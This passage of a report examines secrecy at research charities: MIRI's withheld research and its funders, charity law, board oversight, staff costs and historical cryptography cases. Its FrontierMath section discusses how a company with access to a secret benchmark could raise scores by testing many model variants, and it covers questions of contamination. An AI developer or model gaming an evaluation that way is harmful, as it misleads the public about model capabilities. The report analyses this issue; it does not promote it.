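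This process produced two grants during the secret period. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $7,703,750, nearly three times as much. Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists only $6,243,750 of that in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*. The other $1.46 million presumably came from another donor, who may have relied on the committee's judgement.

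Averaging gave every member some influence, but the average doesn't show how much they agreed. A $4 million grant could mean that every member wanted $4 million, or that half wanted $8 million and half wanted nothing. If one member of five had read the secret research, thought it worthless and voted for nothing, while the other four each voted for $4 million, MIRI would still have received $3.2 million. Because members were dividing a fixed budget, a larger grant could also reflect a bigger budget or weaker alternatives rather than a better opinion of MIRI.

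Open Philanthropy wrote that it had struggled to understand each organisation well enough to provide sufficient oversight, given how much of their funding it supplied, and that it wasn't scrutinising them as much as it ideally wanted to. It also thought that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated. It hoped that a committee would help, but closed the committee in February 2022 and gave the job to its grantmaking teams.

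#### Whether anyone read the secret research

The public record doesn't show whether any funder read MIRI's secret research. Neither grant page mentions unpublished results, and the "materials submitted by the organizations" could have been anything from a budget to an unpublished proof. A funder could still have read the research without saying so publicly, because Open Philanthropy no longer wrote in depth about most of its grants, and a funder that had seen secret work might have promised not to mention it.

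The grants are poor evidence of what the committee thought of the secret programme. Both were for general support, and the 2019 grant was also meant to fund internships, workshops and a summer fellowship. The committee made the 2020 grant in February, about two months after MIRI reported disappointing results and ten months before MIRI announced that the programme had largely failed. The committee may have seen promise in the secret research, or it may have valued MIRI's staff and other work enough to fund them anyway. A small donor could not tell from the grants whether the committee approved of the research.

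### What an insider's approval is worth

Suppose a donor thinks that a secret programme has a 30% chance of being good. An insider reads the work and approves it. This insider approves 80% of good programmes and 30% of bad ones, since even a competent reader sometimes misses a flaw. Out of 100 such programmes, the insider would approve 24 of the 30 good ones and 21 of the 70 bad ones. The donor's estimate should therefore rise to

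24 / (24 + 21) ≈ 53%.

If a second insider with the same error rates judges the work independently and also approves, the estimate rises to

(0.3 × 0.8²) / (0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.3²) ≈ 75%.

But if the second insider shares the first one's views, the second approval leaves the estimate at 53%. This is a common problem in a small field, where the people qualified to read the work often know one another. Open Philanthropy called its own committee "a small set of close-in people".

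| What the donor learns | Chance that the programme is good |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| One insider approves | 53% |
| Two independent insiders approve | 75% |
| Two insiders approve, but the second always agrees with the first | 53% |
| Two insiders approve, and the second copies the first half of the time | 61% |
| One independent insider approves and another refuses | 25% |
| The charity consulted three independent insiders and says only that at least one approved | 39% |
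| One insider refuses | 11% |

A charity that chooses which insiders' verdicts to report can make weak evidence look strong. A bad programme has a 66% chance of winning approval from at least one of three independent insiders. A donor who hears about one approval, and doesn't know that the charity consulted three people, would put the chance that the programme is good at 53% when the right figure is 39%. Refusals are very informative, but small donors seldom hear about them, because a funder who dislikes a programme can spend the money elsewhere without announcing it.

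The answer also depends on what the insider did. Someone who only interviewed the staff and read the budget might approve 80% of good programmes but also 60% of bad ones. Approval would then raise the estimated chance that a programme is good from 30% to only 36%. A donor who assumed that the insider had read the research would make the mistake that worried Open Philanthropy.

These error rates are invented, and a real donor would struggle to estimate them. The best evidence would be the insider's past opinions of secret work that later became public, but few insiders have such a record. The insider may also have considered only whether the research was good, not whether the charity was right to withhold it.

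### A funder with its own interests: FrontierMath

Larks's proposal works only if the large donor wants roughly what the small donors and the public want. OpenAI's funding of a mathematics test shows what can happen when they want different things. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished problems for measuring how well AI models do mathematics. Epoch kept the problems secret because a model that has seen the answers during training can score well without being able to solve them, not because the problems were dangerous. The public still had to rely on whoever had access.

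On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support for the benchmark to a new version of its paper. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that Epoch hadn't actively told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about the funding. More than 60 had contributed, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email.

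#### The terms and the apology

A few days later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the main terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing.
- Epoch can test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.
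- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement publicly. It asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who was paying and what they could see, and that Epoch should have insisted on being open with its contributors. But Epoch AI later said the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if the contract protected only OpenAI's identity and the details of its access. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, acknowledged that Epoch had disclosed the relationship only to contributors who explicitly asked.

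Epoch had approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, so it may have had little bargaining power. Many small charities would also find it hard to refuse a sponsor's demand for secrecy. Weak bargaining power would explain the bad terms better than it would explain why Epoch failed to tell contributors what the terms allowed.

#### What OpenAI could do with access

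Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Readers urged Epoch to get this in writing, but one contributor doubted that a written promise would be reassuring either, since nobody could easily check whether OpenAI had kept it.

A promise not to train on the problems also did not rule out the use that worried some critics most. A company that can run a test whenever it likes can try it on many experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score, so it benefits from the problems without training on them. OpenAI denied that FrontierMath data had guided the development of o3 or its predecessor o1 at all. That may well be true, because OpenAI had received the problems only shortly before it announced o3, but outsiders could not confirm it.

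One commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* suspected that some contributors had hoped to reduce the risk from AI by building a warning sign of dangerous abilities. If so, they had instead helped a company develop those abilities sooner. Another reader thought better public information about AI was probably worth some acceleration. The contributors could have weighed this trade-off themselves if they had known about OpenAI's funding before they started.

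The 50 withheld solutions were supposed to provide an independent check. Withholding them would make accidental contamination less likely, and a company that wanted to cheat would have to involve people who might later talk. But it wouldn't stop a determined cheat. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, dismissed the check as an illusion because OpenAI would still see the problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them.

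Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. Epoch published its own results on 18 April 2025, and Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that the model scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI had originally stated. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated in December, because the model it released in April was different from the one it had tested, and its own test may have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. Epoch's right to run its own tests and publish the results turned out to be the most useful term in the contract, because the public could not have seen the gap without it.

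#### Errors in the secret problems

Secrecy also kept most mathematicians from checking the problems. At one point Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of them, and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. But in May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final figure as 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

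By then OpenAI had been able to see most of the problems and solutions for well over a year. The public record doesn't show whether it noticed the errors earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, OpenAI paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026, so it may have helped to find the errors. A funder that can see secret work doesn't necessarily check it, so small donors shouldn't assume that it has.

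#### What Epoch changed

In January 2025, Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part. In June, it also committed to owning its future benchmarks, giving AI companies equitable access to them, and naming the funders of each benchmark when it was released.

Epoch AI's next major mathematics benchmark largely followed these rules. *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems, launched in July 2026, that Epoch alone owns. Anyone can buy access to the programs that check whether an answer is right, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. Nobody knew the answers when Epoch chose the problems, so a sponsor couldn't obtain them in advance, which is a better safeguard than a promise not to look at them.

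The reforms didn't undo the original deal, and Epoch AI still discloses that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the older benchmark. Once a charity has given away ownership of its work, it needs the owner's agreement to change that contract, though it can negotiate better terms in future ones.

### Terms for funding secret work

Funders have the most influence before they pay. By the end of 2021, MIRI had about $30 million in cash and pledges, largely from cryptocurrency donations, and wasn't running a fundraiser. Larks had warned in 2018 that large reserves can let a charity act without having to convince donors. A funder that wants to examine secret work should make access a condition of the grant and pay in instalments, so that the charity has a reason to keep to the terms.

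#### A named technical reader

The funder and the charity should agree on who will read the work before anyone sees it. This stops the charity from consulting several experts and reporting only the favourable opinion. The reader must know enough to find a serious mistake. A foundation's own staff often don't, so the funder may have to pay an outside specialist. If it pays two, they should come from different professional circles.

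If the funder names the person who read the unpublished work, other donors can check that reader's expertise and look for personal ties to the charity. If the work is valuable enough to make the reader a target for thieves, the funder can instead publish the reader's field and any conflicts of interest. Donors would then have to trust the funder's description, so this should be an exception.

#### Dated milestones

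The charity and the funder should write down what results they expect by particular dates, and what would persuade them to stop. For example, a mathematical programme might aim to prove its main conjecture, or find a counterexample, within a year. A reader with access to the unpublished work can see whether it succeeded, and the charity can announce the outcome without revealing the conjecture.

Donors could also learn how many hours staff spent on a secret project, broadly what kind of project it was, and whether it was still active. These facts are often harmless to share. A MIRI employee has acknowledged that fear of speeding up dangerous AI isn't what stops the charity from publishing complete lists of its outputs and spending.

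Milestones work less well for exploratory research, where a team may learn after three months that it chose the wrong problem. Researchers may also choose easy targets if they would lose their salaries for missing one. When a team misses a date, the funder should therefore ask the reader for an explanation rather than cancel the grant automatically. MIRI's frankness in 2019 gave donors useful information without revealing any results, and funders should make it safe for organisations to be that frank.

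#### The funder's own interests

The written grant agreement should state who owns the results, who may see them and what they may do with them, including indirect uses such as testing experimental models against a secret benchmark. The charity should be free to name the funder from the start, and anyone who contributes work should know the terms before they begin.

A funder should also disclose whether it sells a competing product or owns shares in a company that would gain from the research. A foundation that sells nothing may still want to hear that its money was well spent, especially if it persuaded other donors to give. It should publish how much it has given and any close ties between its staff and the charity's.

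#### A statement of what the funder examined

Finally, the funder should tell other donors what its reader did and didn't examine. A useful statement might read: "Our reader chose six of the charity's fourteen unpublished papers and found a serious error in one. She did not assess whether publishing them would be dangerous, and the charity refused to show her a seventh." Donors could then judge roughly how much weight to give the approval.

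A funder that has read none of a charity's unpublished research should disclose that too. A statement such as "We based this grant on the charity's staff and published record, and none of us read its secret research" reveals nothing dangerous. If Open Philanthropy had published a statement like that, or one confirming that somebody had read the research, MIRI's other donors would have known how much they could infer from its grants.

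## Legal duties, the board and the staff

Even if a donor agrees to pay for research that won't be published, the law may not allow a charity to keep it secret. Charities get tax relief because they are supposed to benefit the public. American and English law both treat publication as the usual way for research to do that, though neither requires a charity to publish everything.

### US tax law

Most American research charities are exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. The IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019) sets out the detailed rules, known as Treasury Regulation 1.501(c)(3)-1. A scientific charity must carry out its research in the public interest, and paragraph (d)(5) gives three ways to meet that requirement:

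- The charity makes its results available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis.
- It does the research for the federal government, a state or a local government.
- It directs the research towards benefiting the public.

A charity that withholds a result completely cannot use the first route. Managed access might qualify if anyone who met published conditions could get the material, but sharing it with a few trusted friends would not.

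Research for a government doesn't have to be public. This exception doesn't cover a charity that does its own research and later shows it to an agency, because the work must be done for the government from the start. Even for the research institute in the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 65-60* (1965), which worked under government contracts, agencies usually cleared more than 90% of the material in its reports for public release.

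The third route suits safety research best. The regulation gives four examples: helping to educate university students in science, obtaining scientific information that is then published, looking for a cure for a disease, and attracting industry to an area. Only the second depends on publication. A charity working to prevent an engineered pandemic could argue that its work resembles the search for a cure, since people would benefit from its success even if they never read the research.

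A separate rule makes this argument harder to use. A charity can't qualify as a scientific organisation if it keeps control of "more than an insubstantial portion" of the patents, copyrights, processes or formulae from its research and doesn't make them available to the public. The regulation gives no percentage. A new way to train AI systems is probably a process, and US copyright now covers papers and code as soon as they're written. A charity that withholds two results in a hundred is therefore much less likely to break this rule than one that withholds nearly everything.

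The regulation does allow a charity to give one person exclusive use of a patent or process if that is the only practicable way for it to benefit the public. A charity could cite this to show that the rules permit restricted access for the public's benefit. But the exception is for inventions that someone will use, so it does not cover those that nobody should use.

The closest official ruling, the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976), concerned business secrecy in research that companies paid a scientific charity to do. The IRS accepted publication delays that gave a sponsor reasonable time to apply for a patent, but not longer delays or complete secrecy for the sponsor's business reasons. It treated research withheld in those ways as an unrelated business, which can make the income taxable but doesn't by itself end the charity's tax exemption.

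A charity that withholds research for safety reasons could argue that its secrecy protects the public, not a paying customer. An opponent could reply that the IRS considered such research beneficial because publication adds to public knowledge. That reply is stronger against a charity that relies on publication to qualify than against one whose research benefits the public in some other way.

A charity could also qualify as educational, for example by running workshops. But only an insubstantial part of its activities may fall outside its exempt purposes, so a few workshops couldn't justify a large secret programme that benefited nobody.

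### The law in England and Wales

Under English law, research is charitable only if the resulting knowledge is meant to be shared. The leading statement of this test comes from *McGovern v Attorney-General* (1982), in which Amnesty International sought charitable status for a trust covering some of its work. Mr Justice Slade refused because the trust's main purposes were political, but he accepted that its human rights research could have been charitable on its own.

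The Charity Commission's *Analysis of the law underpinning The Advancement of Education for the Public* (2008) gives his test. A trust for research will ordinarily be charitable only if:

1. the subject is useful to study
2. the trust contemplates sharing the knowledge with others
3. the trust benefits the public or a sufficiently important section of it.

The second condition is fairly easy to meet, because judges will readily assume that a research trust intends to share its results unless there is evidence otherwise. A written policy of withholding results by default might be such evidence, so a charity should say in the same policy how it expects people to benefit from its work eventually.

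The Charity Commission's *Research by Higher Education Institutions* explains what counts as sharing. It is written for universities but rests on the same court decisions. Useful knowledge must reach the public, although a charity can sometimes achieve this by applying its results for the public's benefit instead of publishing them. An AI safety group that helped developers install a fix could argue that it had done this.

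The guidance also lets a charity give access only to research institutions and to people with sufficient reason to study the material. The charity should then catalogue the material and make its existence public. In this report's terms, the Commission accepts some private results but gives no support to secret ones. It wrote this rule for material of limited interest, so a charity can apply it to dangerous material only by analogy.

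The Commission normally expects the results of commercially sponsored research to be public within six months. The longer a charity delays beyond the normal academic timetable, the more it has to do to show the delay is reasonable. Research that a charity never shares or applies isn't charitable, and the charity can justify paying for it only as a way to raise funds.

Two other principles help a charity that is cautious about publishing. Under the Charity Commission's *Public benefit*, any harm from a charity's purpose must not outweigh the benefit, so trustees have a legal reason to consider the harm publication might do. The Court of Appeal also held, in *In re Koeppler's Will Trusts* (1986), that a gift to the Wilton Park conferences was charitable even though the conferences were private. The participants came from many fields and were likely to pass on what they had learned.

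### What nobody has settled

None of these rulings concerned a charity that withheld research because it feared the results were dangerous. Nobody knows how much research an American charity could withhold on safety grounds before it lost its exemption, or how long an English charity could postpone publication if it couldn't foresee when publishing would be safe. MIRI has operated as a charity throughout the period in which it has kept research secret. This suggests that secrecy doesn't automatically end an exemption, but it doesn't show that the IRS approved the policy, because the IRS audits only a small fraction of charities each year.

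An English charity can reduce its risk by asking the Charity Commission for formal advice under section 110 of the Charities Act 2011. Trustees who follow that advice are generally protected from claims that they broke their duties, provided they told the Commission the important facts. In their request, they can describe the policy and the kinds of danger without sending the research. An American charity can ask a tax lawyer for a written opinion, which is useful evidence of care but doesn't bind the IRS.

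#### What public filings reveal

A charity that keeps its research secret must still publish a lot about itself. Larger American charities file Form 990 each year, giving their income and spending, their directors' names, senior staff pay, and a description of their three largest programmes. They must also state whether they have written policies on conflicts of interest and whistleblowing. Anyone can ask to see the last three returns and the original application for tax exemption. The IRS can remove trade secrets and processes from the public copy of the application if releasing them would hurt the charity, and other information if releasing it would harm national defence.

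In England and Wales, trustees of registered charities must explain in their annual report how they carried out the charity's purposes for the public benefit. Stating only that the charity did research is a poor explanation if nobody outside the charity has seen any of it.

A charity's filings can show that it spent $4 million on a programme, employed 15 people and described the work in one vague paragraph for three years. A sudden fall in spending may also reveal that a secret programme has ended, so a charity should check its filings before promising anyone that the programme's existence will stay secret.

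### What directors must know

Directors have to make these legal judgements, and they need information to do so. Under California's law for charitable corporations, a director must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, which includes making reasonable inquiries. Directors may rely on staff and outside experts they reasonably consider competent, but must ask further questions when circumstances call for it. Most other states have similar rules.

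The Charity Commission also expects trustees to inform themselves adequately, consider everything relevant and manage conflicts of interest. They can delegate decisions about individual projects but remain responsible for them. The Commission doesn't usually revisit a decision, even if it proves mistaken, as long as the trustees followed a sound process and reached a conclusion that a reasonable board could have reached.

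Directors need to know that a secret programme exists, what it costs, what kind of harm staff fear, who decided to withhold the results, who disagreed, and whether anyone without a stake in the programme has checked the work. Not every director needs to know the formula or the genetic sequence.

Directors who don't ask about safety may be sued, as an American company case shows. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for learning about food safety. Donors usually can't sue a charity's directors in this way, but a state attorney general can. The directors of a charity that handles dangerous research would find it hard to justify having no system for learning about the danger.

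#### Why a lay board sees only part of the problem

A board that can't understand the research can still supervise money and conduct. An auditor can confirm that the charity spent its research budget on researchers, and an investigator can look into a complaint about bullying, but neither can tell the board whether the research is correct. If the research director says that a programme is promising but too dangerous to describe, lay directors can only take the director's word for it or ask someone else who can assess the claim.

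Board members may also hear bad news late. Friedman and Wolcott quote a rule of thumb that information flows efficiently through organisations, except when bad news has to travel upward. Secrecy makes this worse, because outside critics can't warn the board either.

#### A technical director or an outside adviser

The board can appoint one technically competent director and authorise that person to read everything. This director can choose which papers to read, question junior researchers, and tell the board whether the managers' summaries are fair. In California, directors of charitable corporations have a legal right to inspect all the corporation's records, although courts have sometimes limited similar rights. Managers there therefore can't simply use a need-to-know rule to keep a director away from the research.

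The other directors still have to trust the technical director, but at least they aren't relying on someone who is asking them to fund his or her own project. The arrangement fails if the technical director is a close friend of the lead researcher or once helped to design the programme. It also fails if the technical director has doubts but can't explain them without revealing secrets. The board should agree in advance on questions the technical director can answer safely, such as whether the programme has met its last target. It should also let the technical director call in a second reader.

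An outside adviser is easier to find than a technical director, and the board can choose a different one for each subject. Advisers don't share responsibility for the charity's reputation, so they may find it easier to say that a programme has failed. But they have no vote and see only what their contract allows. A charity with one or two withheld papers probably needs only an adviser. If secret work takes up most of the budget, the board should have a technical director as well.

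### Need-to-know rules and confidentiality agreements

Under a need-to-know rule, staff learn about a project only if their own work requires it. Suppose a charity has 12 researchers in four teams of three, and each person has a 95% chance of keeping everything they know secret. If everyone knows about all four projects, there is a 46% chance that all of them leak. If each team knows only its own project, each project has a 14% chance of leaking. The chance that at least one leaks is still 46%, but one careless person can no longer expose all four.

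The drawback of keeping secret work within each team is that researchers talk to each other less. Twelve researchers form 66 pairs, but only 12 of those pairs are on the same team. The other 54 pairs can't discuss their secret work, even if one person has already solved the other's problem. A manager who knows about every project can introduce them, but must first notice the connection between their projects, which each team understands better than the manager does.

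Staff usually promise secrecy in a confidentiality agreement. Conjecture asks employees and interns to sign one that repeats its policy on hazardous information. Its coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate. If the coordinator is the suspect, the next person in the chain of succession decides instead, and the company may bring in outside reviewers. Conjecture promises not to dismiss anyone for raising a concern in good faith, except in egregious cases, which gives staff a reason to report a mistake early enough to contain it.

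A good confidentiality agreement says which research it covers and when the restriction ends or comes up for renewal. It shouldn't cover information about bad management or lawbreaking. US federal labour law also gives most employees who aren't supervisors the right to discuss their pay and working conditions with colleagues.

#### Costs to the staff

Three years of secret work can leave a young researcher with no papers and little to say in a job interview. A prospective employer has to rely on the charity's reference, so a researcher who leaves after a dispute needs a good reference from the people they argued with. The charity can help by giving everyone some publishable work and by asking an outside reviewer who has seen the secret research to write references.

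Secrecy also weakens collaboration beyond the charity. The forum post *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* calls information hazards a major obstacle to sound judgement among people who try to prevent biological catastrophes. Two experts may disagree because one knows something the other doesn't, and neither may be able to say that this is the reason.

Keeping secrets can also be lonely. Conjecture warned staff that it could take an emotional toll, particularly on young people who had moved abroad and socialised mostly with colleagues. Two employees outside the senior leadership volunteered to listen to anyone with concerns. The company also considered giving secret projects a support person who would know roughly what the work was but not how it was done. However, it said it would generally avoid hiring people who had difficulty keeping secrets, which gives staff a reason not to admit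 they are struggling.

### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI

The most detailed public account of these costs is *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and left before it announced its policy of withholding most results. Her account also discusses the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely connected nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning.

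Taylor recalled that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. Many of her colleagues had secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that they had a secret project. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

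Nobody pressed Taylor to sign a nondisclosure agreement when she left. But she wrote that people had discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when advanced AI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing it would make AI come sooner. She was also afraid to criticise MIRI. When she mentioned the possibility of whistleblowing, an acquaintance suggested that she talk to Chelsea Manning, who had gone to prison for leaking US military documents.

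She had a psychotic episode in October 2017, which she said involved psychedelic drugs, and during it she believed she could destroy the world. She thought this was unsurprising after more than a year among people who encouraged her to consider whether a blog post might destroy the world. She also wrote that she had done some of her best research at MIRI and didn't regret working there.

#### The replies

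Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them. But he recognised some of the conversations and felt she had misconstrued them. For example, she had described a nanotechnology plan as something he said was necessary, when he had meant it as his best current idea and wasn't very confident in it. He said they had often misunderstood each other in this way. Taylor thanked him, linked to his correction from her post, and accepted that some of her wording could have implied more than she meant.

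A former colleague who had been at MIRI for almost exactly the same period as Taylor was sympathetic, but saw a large difference between MIRI and Leverage Research, the troubled organisation Taylor had compared it to. Soares said this account more or less matched his own memories.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disputed Taylor's explanation of the mental health problems. He argued that most of the people who became ill belonged to a separate social circle, which he said encouraged paranoia and drug use, and that MIRI had been right to be concerned about her. He admitted that he didn't have hard evidence for all of this. Taylor replied to him and other critics in a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). She noted that her first post's vote score had fallen from above 200 before Alexander commented to 61, while his comment had reached 382.

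Neither the votes nor the two accounts can establish what made anyone ill. The votes show only whom readers found more persuasive. Taylor is a better witness to MIRI's rules, because she worked under them, and Soares and Alexander didn't challenge her description of the rule against asking colleagues about their work. But her account is one person's memory from about four years later, and it can't show how staff felt after the 2018 announcement, when some said that secrecy helped them think freely.

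Readers also argued about whether the rule made sense. One thought it was absurd to stop people who understood the danger from talking to each other. Another replied that armies and intelligence agencies routinely divide up information, because even trustworthy people make mistakes. A third, who had done classified work, said one flaw in that model was that employees there had good reason to hide mental health or money problems, since they could lose their security clearance and perhaps their job if they admitted to them.

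A charity can avoid this by choosing a confidant who is allowed to hear about secret projects but has no influence over anyone's pay, access or promotion. It should also write its restrictions down. Taylor described informal pressure with no clear limits, which left her unsure whether she could even discuss the pressure.

### Reporting wrongdoing without revealing the research

Employees can report most wrongdoing without describing any dangerous science. For example, if a director deletes an assessor's objection from the decision log, an employee can report who deleted it, when, and the case number, without saying what the research found. The same is true of stolen money, a false statement to donors or a threat against a colleague.

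The employee should leave the research where it is and refer to documents by number or title, because copying them could cause a leak and weaken the employee's legal position. If an investigator needs to see the science, the employee can suggest an expert who is already cleared and ask how to transfer the files securely before sending anything. The charity should make reporting easier by naming an outside lawyer or reviewer who can receive complaints about anyone, including the director.

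US law offers some protection to people who disclose research that is itself evidence of a suspected violation of law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows them to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate the suspected violation. Employers that don't mention this protection in their confidentiality agreements lose some of the damages they could otherwise claim from an employee. The Act doesn't permit anyone to publish the secret or to disclose classified information unlawfully.

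Several other laws protect a nonprofit's staff from retaliation, but each has gaps:

| Law | Whom it covers | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Federal contractor and grantee law (41 U.S.C. 4712) | Employees of organisations with federal contracts or grants | Gross mismanagement or waste of that money, related lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Federal tax whistleblower law (26 U.S.C. 7623(d)) | Employees generally | Suspected violations of tax law |
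| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | Suspected violations of any law or regulation |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, and some contractors, in New York | Suspected lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Staff who manage the most serious safety risks at developers of the largest AI models | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or violations of the Act |
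| Employment Rights Act 1996 (Great Britain) | Employees and many other workers, but not usually volunteers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health and safety, environmental damage, or attempts to conceal them |

US federal law also makes it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. In Great Britain, a confidentiality agreement cannot stop a worker from making a report that the 1996 Act protects. The Charity Commission is one of the bodies that can receive such reports.

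These laws mostly protect reports to managers, regulators or the police, and give much less protection to someone who goes to a newspaper. The report must also concern something illegal or dangerous. An employee of a privately funded charity in California who believes that its secret research is worthless may have no legal protection for telling anyone, because wasting donors' money on a bad theory is usually lawful. Protection for that employee has to come from the charity's own policy.

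### A checklist for the board

1. Get written legal advice on how the charity's withheld research benefits the public, and review it if the share of withheld work grows.
2. Keep a catalogue of withheld results, and publish at least the number and general subjects unless that would itself be dangerous.
3. Appoint a technical director or outside adviser who can choose what to read and has no stake in the research.
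4. At least once a year, ask what each secret programme cost, whether it met its targets, and who objected to withholding its results.
5. Compare the charity's public filings with what it tells donors and staff.
6. Limit confidentiality agreements to named kinds of research, and tell staff in writing what they remain free to discuss.
7. Give staff a cleared confidant outside management, and make sure they can leave with a fair reference.
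8. Name an outside person who can receive complaints, and forbid retaliation even when the complaint concerns bad research rather than a broken law.

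## When to end the secrecy

Each result in a charity's catalogue of withheld research needs a date on which somebody has to decide again whether to withhold it. The reason for secrecy can disappear without anyone at the charity noticing, if another group publishes the same finding or the people at risk install a fix. The danger can also grow, for example when equipment that only a few laboratories could afford becomes cheap. Meanwhile, the staff who understood the result leave or forget the details, so a charity that waits too long may have nobody who can judge it.

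### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes that need. The recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second, private key to decrypt it. Most of the security protocols in regular use on the internet are based on this idea and on digital signatures, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

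James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ proved in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible, but couldn't find a practical method. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, within six weeks of joining the agency. In his system, the private key is a pair of large prime numbers and the public key is their product, which outsiders can't easily split back into the two primes. Malcolm Williamson, a colleague, devised a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

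GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997, long after American academics had made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and Williamson's method in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in 1977 with RSA, which is nearly the same as Cocks's method. Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* gives the dates of the internal reports and the academic papers, which show how long the secrecy was effective.

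| Discovery | GCHQ report | Academic publication | Secrecy before rediscovery | Secrecy after rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | 21 years 6 months |
| Cocks's method | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | 20 years 8 months |
| Williamson's key exchange | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months | 21 years 1 month |

The last row understates Williamson's lead because he wrote up his method long after he thought of it. The secrecy around Cocks's method lasted 24 years, but someone else published the method about a seventh of the way through.

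GCHQ gained little even from those early years. It shared the method with allied agencies but decided not to use it. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks explains that the method would have needed special hardware and would still have been very slow. Foreign governments would have faced the same obstacle. The delay may have helped GCHQ's eavesdroppers, since starting public research later probably delayed strong public encryption, though most people outside intelligence agencies would consider that a harm.

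Secrecy also kept the idea from people who might have found more uses for it. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argued that GCHQ discovered the mathematics but never understood its significance. Soldiers get their keys through a chain of command and, unlike businesses and private citizens, seldom need to exchange secure messages with strangers. Schneier went too far in writing that GCHQ didn't see the method as a solution to managing keys, because Ellis recalled that the armed forces' difficulties with keys started him thinking. But Schneier pointed out that digital signatures never occurred to GCHQ. If GCHQ had published in 1973, somebody might have invented them a few years sooner, though computers were then too slow for most people to benefit.

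It is hard to see what the secrecy protected after 1977. Ellis wrote that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only after clearly demonstrating that keeping it can bring no further benefit. This test is very hard to meet, because a cautious official can always imagine some remaining benefit.

GCHQ doesn't seem to have watched closely for rediscovery either. Cocks learned about RSA when he happened to read about it in *Scientific American*. The agency finally released his work a few days after Ellis died, because Cocks was due to give a public talk on a newer idea and expected awkward questions.

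### The elliptic-curve seeds

An organisation can also lose the explanation for something it never needed to hide. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, which are equations that computers use to sign and encrypt messages. The NSA had supplied a 20-byte number, called a seed, for each curve. Anyone could check that a curve came from its seed, but the NSA didn't explain where the seeds came from. If the agency had secretly known how to break a small class of curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve.

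The suspicion of the NIST curves had some basis, since the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). In 2019 the security engineer Steve Weis asked NIST for its records on the curves, and NIST replied that it had none, according to MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*.

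Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who reportedly produced the seeds, remembered making them from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Neither he nor the colleague who wrote the code could recall the exact words. Solinas died in 2023. That year Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the original sentence, and people tried to guess it.

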